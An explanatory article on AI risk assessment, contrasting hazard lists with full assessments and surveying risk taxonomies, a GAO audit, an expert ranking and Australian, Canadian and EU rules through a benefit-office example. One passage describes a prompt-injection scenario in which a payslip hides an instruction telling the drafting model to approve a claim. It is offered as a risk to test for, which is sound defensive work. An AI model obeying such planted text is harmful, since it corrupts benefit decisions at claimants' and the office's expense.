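# Risk assessment for AI systems: when a list of hazards is not enough and what a full assessment contains

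## What is the difference between a list of hazards and a risk assessment?

A risk assessment is a structured study of how a particular system or activity could cause harm, how likely and how severe that harm would be, and whether the risk is acceptable. The practice developed in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly carry out assessments too. A list of hazards is a simpler document that names ways AI in general can cause harm, such as biased output, leaked personal data and misinformation, without examining a particular system. People can easily mistake a completed checklist for an assessment, even though most of the work remains to be done.

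Suppose a benefit office decides 40,000 claims a year. It plans to have a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, draft each decision for a caseworker to sign. Someone at the office goes through a general list of AI hazards and ticks "errors and over-reliance". The entry is correct, since the model will make errors and caseworkers may trust it too much. But the office can't base any decision on it, and the same entry would apply to a model with a low-stakes task, such as writing the canteen menu.

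In a more specific version, the model misreads a claimant's irregular income, such as wages from shifts that change every week, and drafts a refusal. The caseworker signs it, and the household goes without the money and falls behind on rent. This version shows who is harmed, how the harm happens, and several points where the office could step in.

### Hazard, harm, risk and what remains

Writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) tried to restore their meanings in safety engineering. A hazard is a condition that can lead a system to produce harm. Harm is damage to health, life, property or the environment and, with AI, usually also to people's rights and to society. Risk includes both the probability that the hazard occurs and the severity of the resulting harm.

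In an informal example from Khlaaf, the hazard is that a language model's output encodes bias that hurts some groups more than others. Khlaaf states the risk by rating this hazard "critical" for severity and "occasional" for likelihood, meaning a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. The example shows the form of a risk statement, but a usable one would also need a unit for the probability, such as per output, per user or per year, which Khlaaf doesn't give.

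The European Union's AI Act defines risk in nearly the same way, as the probability that harm occurs combined with "the severity of that harm" (European Commission, *Article 3*).

The best-known general standard, the International Organization for Standardization's *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018), defines risk differently, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) prefer the harm-based definition for advanced AI because ISO 31000 is mainly about risks to the organisation, while AI also puts society at risk.

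In the benefit office, the choice of definition affects which harms the assessment finds. A wrongful refusal that the claimant never appeals costs the office nothing and may even help it meet its budget, so an assessment built around the office's own objectives could miss it. Under the AI Act's definition, assessors would look for that refusal. ISO 31000 is still usable here if the office includes fair treatment of claimants among its objectives, which the standard allows, and ISO also asks organisations to consider stakeholders' views.

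A system can also create hazards when it works as intended. Khlaaf criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe once it does what they intended, because a system can meet its specification and still hurt people. For example, if the office asked for clear, confident, well-written drafts and got them, caseworkers might check them less carefully than they would clumsy ones.

A scenario is the chain of events from hazard to harm. A mitigation is a measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe, and the residual risk is the risk left over afterwards. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which drew heavily on nuclear safety, uses the ocean as an example of a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat is very risky, but crossing it on the liner *Queen Elizabeth* is not, because the ship is a safeguard. The paper expresses this symbolically as risk = hazard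 ÷ safeguards, so adding safeguards can make the risk as small as one likes, but never zero.

Another reason not to expect zero risk after mitigation is that scenarios nobody has thought of may remain. ISO's companion vocabulary, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), notes that this residual risk "can contain unidentified risk".

### Risk as a set of triplets

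Kaplan and Garrick's main contribution was to turn the word "risk" into something an analyst can write down. To analyse a risk, they argued, is to answer three questions about a proposed course of action:

- What can happen?
- How likely is it?
- If it does happen, what are the consequences?

Each possible answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), in which sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The risk is the whole set:

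R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, n

In a footnote, they define a hazard as the same set without the probabilities, {(sᵢ, xᵢ)}. By that definition, a general list of AI hazards does not fully describe even the hazards. "Errors and over-reliance" has no probability, measure of damage or scenario. It is a heading under which somebody could write scenarios, so it only partly answers "What can happen?" Khlaaf similarly criticizes works that try to collect every possible harm from machine-learning models for leaving out how the harms apply to a specific system, what the effects would be and how probable they are.

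I think the difference between a list and a risk assessment is partly one of degree, because the scenarios in an assessment are also categories. Kaplan and Garrick acknowledge that "pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. The rent-arrears scenario likewise covers many households and many sums of money. But Kaplan and Garrick also require that the categories not overlap, and the list entry overlaps heavily with others.

 

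The arrears scenario happens only if the model makes an error and the caseworker trusts it too much. An office that scored "errors" and "over-reliance" separately might count the same household twice. It might also miss the household, if it assumed in the "errors" row that caseworkers catch the model's mistakes and in the "over-reliance" row that the drafts are sound.

People often shorten the definition to "risk is probability times consequence". Kaplan and Garrick call this misleading and prefer "probability *and* consequence". A certain loss of one unit and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a thousand units have the same product, yet few people would treat them alike. Their own summary keeps the two apart. They arrange the scenarios from least to most damaging and add up the probabilities starting from the worst, so that

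Pᵢ = pᵢ + pᵢ₊₁ + … + pₙ

is the probability of damage at least as bad as xᵢ. Plotting P against x gives a falling curve, the "risk curve". Multiplying and adding instead yields only the average of that curve, and the rare disasters disappear into it. Where the damage is of several kinds, such as deaths and lost property, x becomes a set of numbers and the curve a surface.

Analysts rarely know the probabilities exactly, so the paper also gives a fuller version. It replaces each pᵢ with a frequency (how often the scenario would occur over many trials) and a probability distribution for the analyst's uncertainty about that frequency. This version suits the benefit office well because some wrongful refusals are close to certain across 40,000 decisions a year, but the office doesn't know beforehand how many there will be.

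Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American assessment of nuclear accidents from 1975, had objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category for everything not yet thought of and estimating its frequency from the fact that no such event has happened so far. They also pointed out that the alternatives to nuclear reactors have unlisted scenarios too, so incompleteness alone can't settle the choice between them.

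Both answers are weaker for a new AI system. Many years of operation without surprises provide real evidence, but the first month provides very little. The office also has long experience with caseworkers drafting decisions and none with the model doing it, so the "not yet thought of" category should be larger for the new plan than for the old procedure.

Touzet and colleagues apply the triplet to advanced AI and insist on keeping its parts together. Estimates give a full picture of the risk only when they come with scenarios, and scenarios can't support a decision about trade-offs without estimates. They find that most public attempts to estimate AI risk measure what a model can do, which is only an input to the estimate. In the benefit office, a test of how accurately the model reads payslips would be such an input. It would cover the first link in the chain, but not whether caseworkers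 catch the mistakes or how quickly a refused household falls behind with the rent.

### The order of the steps

ISO 31000 defines risk assessment as the "overall process of risk identification, risk analysis and risk evaluation". Before these steps, an organization sets the scope and the risk criteria, which are the rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. A third edition of the standard is at the committee-draft stage, so the wording may change.

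| Step | What the assessors do | In the benefit office |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Fix what the assessment covers and excludes, and set the risk criteria | The drafting model together with the caseworker's signature, and the claimants and households that the decisions affect |
| Identification | Find and describe the risks, with their sources, causes and consequences | The path from misread income to rent arrears, and other paths like it |
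| Analysis | Work out likelihood and severity, allowing for existing controls and for uncertainty | How often the model misreads irregular income, how often caseworkers sign the resulting refusals, and how badly households suffer |
| Evaluation | Compare the results with the criteria | Whether wrongful refusals of that number and severity are acceptable |

The criteria come early because an office that sees its results first can choose a limit that those results already meet. ISO does allow later changes to the criteria, and it describes the whole process as iterative in practice, though diagrams can make it look sequential. For instance, while analysing how drafts are checked, the assessors might discover that some caseworkers never open the claimant's documents. They would then return to identification to add this new scenario.

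*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) defines risk assessment more narrowly, as identification and analysis only. It treats published taxonomies of AI risk as aids to identification, which fairly describes the role of a hazard list. Under this definition, an assessment could give a risk's likelihood and severity without judging whether the risk is acceptable. Readers of a document titled "risk assessment" should therefore check which definition it uses.

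Evaluation can have outcomes other than approval or refusal. ISO's options include doing nothing further, keeping the existing controls, analysing the risk in more depth, reconsidering the objectives and considering mitigations (which ISO calls "risk treatment"). The benefit office might have a caseworker manually calculate every claim with irregular income, to make the arrears scenario less likely. It might also reduce the severity of the harm by making provisional payments during appeals.

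Either measure changes the risk, so the assessors have to analyse and evaluate it again. Khlaaf's assessment template has one column for the risk rating before mitigation and another for the rating after it. ISO warns that mitigations can also introduce new risks. For example, if manual calculation takes three weeks longer, some households will fall into arrears while they wait for a correct decision.

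### Assessment and management

Risk management is the wider, continuing activity that a risk assessment supports. ISO defines it as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk". It includes assigning responsibility, choosing and paying for mitigations, monitoring whether they work, and keeping records. Khlaaf notes that people often conflate risk management with risk assessment, and the confusion can do damage. The benefit office could have a risk policy, a risk officer and a quarterly risk meeting without anyone having worked out how the drafting model might put a household into arrears. It could also commission an excellent assessment and never check whether caseworkers were catching the errors the assessors expected them to catch.

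Kaplan and Garrick argue that risk assessment serves risk management by informing a decision between options. In their view no risk is acceptable in isolation, because people accept a risk only in return for benefits, and only if they can't get the same benefits more safely. An assessment of the office's plan therefore needs to compare it with alternatives, such as leaving drafting to caseworkers or letting the model draft only the claims with a regular salary. Each option has its own set of triplets, costs and benefits.

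The EU's AI Act requires a continuous risk management process for the systems it classes as high-risk, with regular review and updating, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page. *Recital 65*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for this process to be "planned and run throughout the entire lifecycle" of the system. For the benefit office, that would mean returning to the assessment when the supplier replaces the language model or the government changes how it counts income, since either change could alter how often the model misreads a claim.

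## What can a general list of AI hazards do, and where does it fall short?

The general list on which the benefit office ticked "errors and over-reliance" could have come from researchers, a standards body or a government. They all publish hazard lists, and they compile them in quite different ways. Most of the lists label their entries "risks", although few entries include a likelihood.

### Four lists and how their authors made them

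*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), the largest general list of AI hazards, merges many existing classifications of AI risk. For the March 2026 version, the team gathered 17,288 records, used machine-learning software to judge when further screening was no longer worthwhile, and read 91 documents in full. Of these, 43 qualified, and the team later added another 31 that experts recommended. The team extracted 1,725 entries from these 74 documents.

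The team classifies the entries in two ways. One classification records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether it does so on purpose, and whether this happens before or after the system goes into use. The other groups entries by type of hazard or harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The arrears scenario would fall partly under "lack of capability or robustness" and partly under "overreliance and unsafe use". The collection keeps growing, and the December 2025 version alone added nine frameworks and about 200 entries, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

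The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produced a much shorter list with help from an open working group and public comments. The generative AI profile in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists 12 risks that are new or worse with generative AI (models that produce text, images and other content). NIST included only risks that already had evidence and left out speculative ones about future systems. The benefit office would find "confabulation", which includes output that departs from the documents the model received, and "human-AI configuration", which includes over-reliance.

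The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is more a review of the evidence than a checklist. More than 100 experts contributed, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It covers eight risks in three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks", which here means risks from the widespread use of AI (EU law uses the term differently). The 2026 edition narrows the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition covered. An office that relied on this list alone would therefore have no category for a model that misreads some groups' documents more often than others'.

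Irigoyen and colleagues summarise a fourth list, an overview by Hendrycks and colleagues that divides catastrophic risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and "rogue AI". The overview also proposes mitigations, such as stronger biosecurity and strict controls on access to models. Because it is about catastrophes, it has no natural place for harms such as a household's rent arrears.

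### Vocabulary, research and public debate

A shared list helps people notice when they are talking about different things. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which can mean that a model does not leak sensitive data from its training, or that people are free from government surveillance. A supplier and a minister who both promise to protect privacy may be promising different things. Common categories also make it possible to compare large numbers of documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes how researchers at MIT and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, matched over 1,000 AI governance documents to shared classifications of risks, industry sectors and other features.

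Researchers can use lists to find neglected subjects. For example, only 7% of the frameworks in the Repository cover risks from AI systems interacting with each other. Lists can also show where data are lacking. Bengio and colleagues report that people are using AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images, but that there is limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are. Their report makes no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can still base their arguments on the same account of the evidence.

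Counting the entries in a list shows what authors chose to write about, but not how common or severe each harm is. If ten frameworks repeat the same worry, it can appear ten times, however rarely the harm occurs. In the Repository, 62% of the entries that the team coded by cause concern harm after a system goes into use, and 13% concern harm before. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the right balance depends on evidence about frequency and severity, which they didn't collect. They also suggest that regulators use training requirements to address the share of risks that frameworks attribute to human decisions, and technical standards to address the share attributed to AI systems. That may be a sensible way to sort measures, but regulators can't use the percentages to decide how much to spend on each.

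### How well does Khlaaf's objection hold?

Khlaaf criticized collections of harms in 2023, before the Repository and the NIST profile existed. In Khlaaf's view, such collections don't show how a harm applies to a particular system, how probable it is, or how to find it.

NIST notes that whether each risk is present depends on the model, the system and the use. Slattery and colleagues excluded lists made for a single industry or location, and suggest that people working in a narrow field, such as medical diagnostics, may do better with a specialised list.

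They also concede that the Repository doesn't record likelihood, severity or interactions between risks. This information would be hard to include in a general list because likelihoods change faster than headings. For example, biological weapons appear under much the same heading on the NIST list and the international one, but the evidence about the risk changed considerably between 2024 and 2025. In July 2024, NIST cited research in which language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered. During 2025, Bengio and colleagues report, several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

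The third point applies only partly to the newer lists. NIST follows its 12 risks with suggested actions, many of them about testing before deployment and reporting incidents. But general advice to test for confabulation still leaves the benefit office to design the test, which requires knowing what the office does. For example, the office might take 500 old claims with irregular income, have the model draft a decision on each, and compare the drafts with the correct decisions.

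Khlaaf's more fundamental objection is that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to evaluate its risks until someone defines its operating conditions. Khlaaf objects to using a list in place of an assessment, so an assessment could still start with one.

### Seventeen assessments that stopped short

US federal agencies, for example, stopped too early when they assessed AI risks. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the agencies that oversee critical infrastructure, such as water, electricity and food production, to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days. Nine agencies wrote 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors and one subsector. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined all 17 and reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that none was complete.

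The auditors drew six activities from federal guidance and checked them with experts inside and outside GAO. An activity counted as "fully addressed" if the assessment covered all of its elements, and "partially addressed" if the assessment covered at least one but not all.

| Activity | Result across the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 fully, 2 partially |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 fully |
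| Identify potential risks, including threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 16 partially, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk, combining likelihood and impact | None fully |
| Identify mitigations | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
| Match mitigations to risks | 7 partially, 10 not at all |

Only one assessment gave any likelihoods, and none had a measure that combined likelihood with the size of the harm. The assessments sometimes matched mitigations to risks only superficially. For example, one agency wrote that multiple strategies existed to keep networks reliable but didn't name any.

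The agencies did well when they had to write lists, naming uses such as monitoring infrastructure and mitigations such as validation, backup systems and kill switches. They did badly when they had to estimate something or connect one list to another. An official with a limited budget could learn from these documents that backup systems are an option, but not whether to fund them first.

GAO reports several causes. The agencies called the 90-day deadline a significant challenge, and most said that AI was changing quickly and that data on its uses and risks were scarce. Most had also followed a template from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which listed three categories of risk (attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of design and implementation) and had space for the method, uses, risks and mitigations. The template and its guidance contained no instructions to estimate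 likelihoods, assign a level of risk or match mitigations to risks.

The agencies mostly filled in the form they had received, so the audit is weaker evidence about their abilities than the table suggests. It is better evidence about the effect of forms, since officials given headings and a deadline will tend to fill in those headings and add little else. The task was probably also harder because each assessment covered a whole sector, and it is hard to say how likely "a failure of AI" is across many organisations and AI systems. GAO also checked only whether each element was present, so an agency would have received credit even for a badly wrong estimate of likelihood.

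DHS issued a new template in August 2024, asking agencies to match mitigations to particular uses and to include percentages or rankings. GAO found that the template still didn't fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. DHS accepted GAO's recommendation to close these gaps and promised further guidance by 31 March 2025.

GAO still listed the recommendation as open in February 2026, with an estimated completion date of 31 March 2027, two years after the original date. DHS attributed the delay to a March 2025 executive order, under which the government paused its policy on critical infrastructure security for a review. Meanwhile, NIST has announced on its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page an April 2026 concept note for a profile that will guide infrastructure operators towards specific risk management practices.

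### Asking experts to rank the list

One way to add likelihoods to a list of hazards is to ask experts to estimate them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues did this for the Repository's 24 subdomains in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

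For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts did this once assuming that organisations and governments would add no new AI-specific mitigations, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

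Without new mitigations, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new mitigations | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
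| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The order within the table means little, since the averages differ by at most 0.05 on a five-point scale. Saeri and colleagues describe the probabilities as summaries of belief, which nobody has calibrated against real frequencies. Their participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The team reports that the results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but that could be the difference between a 20% chance and a 2% chance, which would call for very different policies.

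Even rough estimates like these can help a research funder or a legislature divide its attention among many problems. The participants also judged that users and the public were the most vulnerable, and that developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies bore most of the responsibility for acting. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, uses these results to argue that society as a whole should deal with AI through enforceable rules and, for some risks, international coordination.

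The ranking would be misleading for the benefit office. "Overreliance and unsafe use" came 20th out of 24 by severity, but caseworkers' trust in the drafts is one of the office's main problems. Weapons and cyberattacks came near the top, though a program that drafts benefit decisions has little to do with building weapons. The office also can't scale the figures down to its own size, because each one combines every use of AI in the world, including hospitals, companion apps and government departments, and doesn't show how often a caseworker signs a wrong refusal.

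The categories are broad even for their intended purpose. Saeri and colleagues note that "weapons and cyberattacks" includes both national programmes to build autonomous weapons and individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. They also didn't ask which mitigations would work, which matters because a funder might reasonably choose a moderate risk with a cheap remedy over a more serious one that nobody knows how to reduce.

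### Why an assessor should still read one

A general list saves an assessor time because someone else has already searched for the hazards. An assessor can go through the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository in an afternoon. In ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, Neil Thompson, one of the researchers behind the Repository, described it as a "comprehensive checklist" and hoped it would reveal where organisations all focus on one risk and overlook others of similar importance.

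A small team of benefits specialists, thinking mainly about claims, would probably miss some risks that mattered. Even the frameworks that Slattery and colleagues collected, which were meant to classify AI risks across many settings, covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, and the most thorough covered 20.

This evidence is indirect because it shows that lists differ, not that people who read them find more hazards. Users do report finding the lists helpful. On the MIT AI Risk Repository website, Ian Eisenberg of the AI governance company Credo AI calls the collection a structured starting point for the company's own classification, though an endorsement on a project's own site is weak support. A better test would be to have two teams assess the same system, one with a list and one without, and compare the hazards they find.

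The benefit office could dismiss most headings in seconds, but others would raise questions that its specialists hadn't considered. For example, one subdomain covers attacks that manipulate an AI system into unsafe output. Claimants upload their own documents for the model to read, so someone could hide an instruction in the text of a payslip, telling the model to draft an approval. A single line in a list is enough to suggest this risk to a benefits specialist who might never have thought of it. To find out whether the trick works, the office would have to include such a payslip in a test claim and see what the model drafts.

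## When do laws and official codes require a full assessment?

The benefit office's country may determine whether the office has to test that payslip. Australia and Canada score a planned use of AI, and the score determines what the office must do next. The EU's AI Act sets requirements mainly according to a list of uses. For the most capable general-purpose models, an EU code ties assessments to events such as a model's release. The United States has instructions for federal agencies and a mixture of state laws.

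### Australia: one medium rating is enough

The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI impact assessment tool* is a twelve-section form for Australian federal agencies. Sections 1 to 4 are a screening, called a threshold assessment, and sections 5 to 12 are the full assessment. Agencies must implement the assessment requirement by 15 December 2026. According to the policy's *AI use case impact assessment* page, they have until 30 April 2027 to deal with their existing uses of AI.

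If the benefit office is one of these agencies, it first checks whether the policy covers its plan. The agency's *Basic information* guidance lists five criteria, and meeting any one puts a plan in scope. The drafting model meets at least two, because it will materially influence administrative decisions about individuals and it uses personal data. Incidental uses, such as a grammar checker in ordinary office software, generally fall outside the policy.

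An assessing officer then rates eight kinds of risk, including unfair discrimination, harm to individuals, loss of privacy and damage to public confidence in the government. For each one, the officer chooses a likelihood and a consequence and looks up the rating in a matrix. The table shows how the 2024 pilot version of the tool, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment*, combined the two:

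| Consequence | Rated low if the harm is | Rated medium if it is | Rated high if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Rare, unlikely or possible | Likely or almost certain | Never |
| Minor | Rare or unlikely | Possible, likely or almost certain | Never |
| Moderate | Rare | Unlikely, possible or likely | Almost certain |
| Major | Never | Rare or unlikely | Possible, likely or almost certain |
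| Severe | Never | Rare | Anything more than rare |

Only 6 of the 25 combinations get a low rating. A moderate harm gets one only if it is rare, and a severe harm never does.

The arrears scenario belongs under harm to individuals. In the agency's *Risk consequence guidance table*, a moderate consequence means noticeable negative effects on the public, and a major one means significant harm "causing distress and potentially lasting damage". With 40,000 claims a year, the officer could hardly rate wrongful refusals below "likely". At that likelihood, the matrix gives a medium rating for a moderate consequence and a high rating for a major one. Under the agency's *Inherent risk assessment* guidance, officers who are unsure choose the higher rating, so the officer enters "high". The whole project is then rated high too, even if the other seven risks are low, because it takes the highest rating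 given to any single risk.

The descriptions of consequences mix how badly a harm affects people with how many people it affects. Under discrimination, for example, "minor" means limited instances affecting a small number of individuals. An officer who read this literally might give that rating to wrongful refusals of a few hundred shift workers, some of whom lose their homes. The office would still have to do the full assessment in this case, because a likely, minor harm rates medium, but the same mistake about a less likely harm could let the office skip it.

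If any risk is medium or higher, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment outcome* lists three options. The office can complete the full assessment, change the system's scope or function until every risk rates low, or drop the plan. It could change the scope, for instance, by having the model point out missing documents and leaving caseworkers to write every decision. The officer would then rate the new plan from the beginning. A second official, the approving officer, has to review and agree with the recommendation.

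The pilot version was more lenient because officers took mitigations into account when they rated a risk. The office could have promised that a caseworker would recalculate every irregular income, then used that promise to rate the risk low and skip the full assessment. In a full assessment, someone might have asked whether caseworkers had the time. Under the current tool, officers rate the risk before any new controls, assuming only the standard ones.

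When the rating is high, the office must put the project under a board or senior executive, report it to the Digital Transformation Agency if it goes ahead, and review it at least once a year. Whatever the rating, an agency must check and update the assessment of an in-scope system after any material change in the system's scope, use or operation. The policy also advises agencies to watch for changes they didn't make, such as a supplier replacing the language model.

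### Canada: the score sets the safeguards

In Canada, a federal department must complete the whole questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* for any automated system that makes or supports an administrative decision. There is no short screening stage. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that review benefit applications and recommend approval or denial to an officer. The requirement still applies if a caseworker signs the decision, or if the system is a pilot whose results affect real clients.

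The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigations, worth up to 77. The system's impact level depends on the risk score as a percentage of the maximum: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV above that. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the risk score.

Suppose the benefit office's system scores 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53%, which is Level III. It would stay there with 61 mitigation points, but a 62nd would take it past the 80% mark, which would lower its risk score to 76.5, or 45%, and move it down to Level II.

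That one point could change how much human oversight a system needs. A 2024 copy of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a human to make the final decision at Level III, and the department's most senior official to approve the system. At Level II, the system may make decisions without direct human involvement and doesn't need that official's approval. A department close to the threshold between the two levels therefore has a strong incentive to find one more mitigation to tick.

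Canada and Australia also give opposite instructions for dealing with uncertainty. A Canadian department that doesn't know an answer selects the option with the lowest score. This seems a mistake for risk questions, because a department that bought its model and knows little about the training data could get a lower risk score than one that built its own and knows the data's faults. As some protection against this, departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before the system goes into use, and they have to publish the final version. A journalist or a claimants' group can then question an answer that looks too favourable.

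The Canadian questionnaire is closer to a detailed screening than to a full risk assessment, even though the government calls it a risk assessment tool. It produces a single impact level, and a department can complete it without working out how a misread payslip could lead to unpaid rent. A higher level brings more safeguards, such as outside expert review, staff training and explanations for refused claimants, but not a separate assessment of scenarios.

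A department must review its answers on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The scope guide counts better analytical capabilities or a new group of clients as significant modifications. Security patches don't count, and neither does retraining that barely affects how the system works.

### The EU AI Act: is the use on the list?

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain two ways a system can become high-risk under the AI Act. One is to be a product that needs an independent safety check under EU law, as some machines and medical devices do, or a safety component of such a product. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to exclude from this category AI used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that shortens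 the wait for a lift would therefore not normally be high-risk, but software that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger would be.

The benefit office would come under the other route, a list of uses in Annex III of the Act, because it uses AI to draft decisions on benefit claims. The list includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

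Being on the list doesn't settle the matter, because Article 6(3) of the Act lets some systems out. A listed system escapes the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions, and if it does one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a human has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
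- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

The office's supplier would have a weak argument if it claimed that the model only prepares for the caseworker's decision, because a draft refusal already contains an answer and a busy caseworker may simply sign it. The argument would be stronger for a program that only sorted uploaded documents into payslips, leases and bank statements.

Under an exception to the filter, a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as their health, behaviour or economic situation. Judging from someone's payslips whether they are poor enough for a benefit probably counts as profiling. A supplier that still believes its system isn't high-risk must document its reasons before putting the system on the market.

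The supplier classifies its own system, under the supervision of national authorities. The classification depends largely on the system's intended purpose, which includes what the supplier says in advertisements as well as in the instructions. According to the draft guidelines, a company that markets an AI system as suitable for almost anything can't avoid the high-risk category just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. An office that buys an ordinary chatbot and uses it to draft benefit decisions could also acquire the legal duties of a provider (the Act's term for the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name).

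The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

### Two assessments of the same system

If a system is high-risk, the Act gives the supplier and the benefit office separate duties. Article 9 requires the supplier to run the continuous risk management process described earlier. This process must cover risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

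Under Article 27, the office must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the system, and send the results to the national authority. This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private retailer that uses AI to sort job applications doesn't need an Article 27 assessment, even though its system is high-risk.

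The division makes sense in the benefit office because the supplier can better measure how often the model misreads irregular income, while the office knows how many drafts a caseworker signs in an hour and how long an appeal takes. It could still fail if each assumes that the other has examined how the model's errors get past the caseworkers. In similar cases, the office may rely on the supplier's existing assessments, but it has to update its own assessment when the facts change.

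Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment when the use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The organisation using the data judges this for itself, although the law gives three examples. One is systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The drafting model is close enough to this example that the office would be unwise to skip the assessment.

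The GDPR test can also cover uses of AI not listed in Annex III if they involve personal data. Where both laws apply, the 2026 amendment lets the office refer to its data protection assessment, or copy the relevant parts, instead of repeating the analysis.

For now, the GDPR is more pressing than the AI Act, because the European Union has postponed the Act's high-risk requirements, including Articles 9 and 27. For the uses in Annex III, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. According to the amendment, the reasons were missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

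Systems already on the market before a cut-off date are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. The amendment applies this exemption to the type and model of a system, so a supplier that sells one copy before that date can keep selling identical ones. That gives suppliers a reason to launch early and change little. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

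### General-purpose models: assessments at events

The language model behind the office's drafts may be a frontier model, whose developer has its own duties. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, identified partly by training compute, to assess and reduce that risk. They can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025. Every model covered by the code's Safety and Security chapter needs an assessment, so the chapter is mostly about when to do one.

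Developers who sign the Code run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at points they define beforehand throughout a model's life. A point might be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development or when more people get access. For example, if a developer tests a new model's hacking skills each month during training and the scores jump in the fourth month, the developer should examine the risk more closely or begin a full assessment early.

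The developer must complete a full assessment, from identifying the systemic risks to judging whether they are acceptable, before it releases the model in the EU.

After release, a full assessment is due again if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The Code gives these examples:

- A condition that the developer had named in advance as invalidating its case has occurred.
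- The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, or will do so.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New evidence casts serious doubt on the earlier tests, or testing methods have improved materially.

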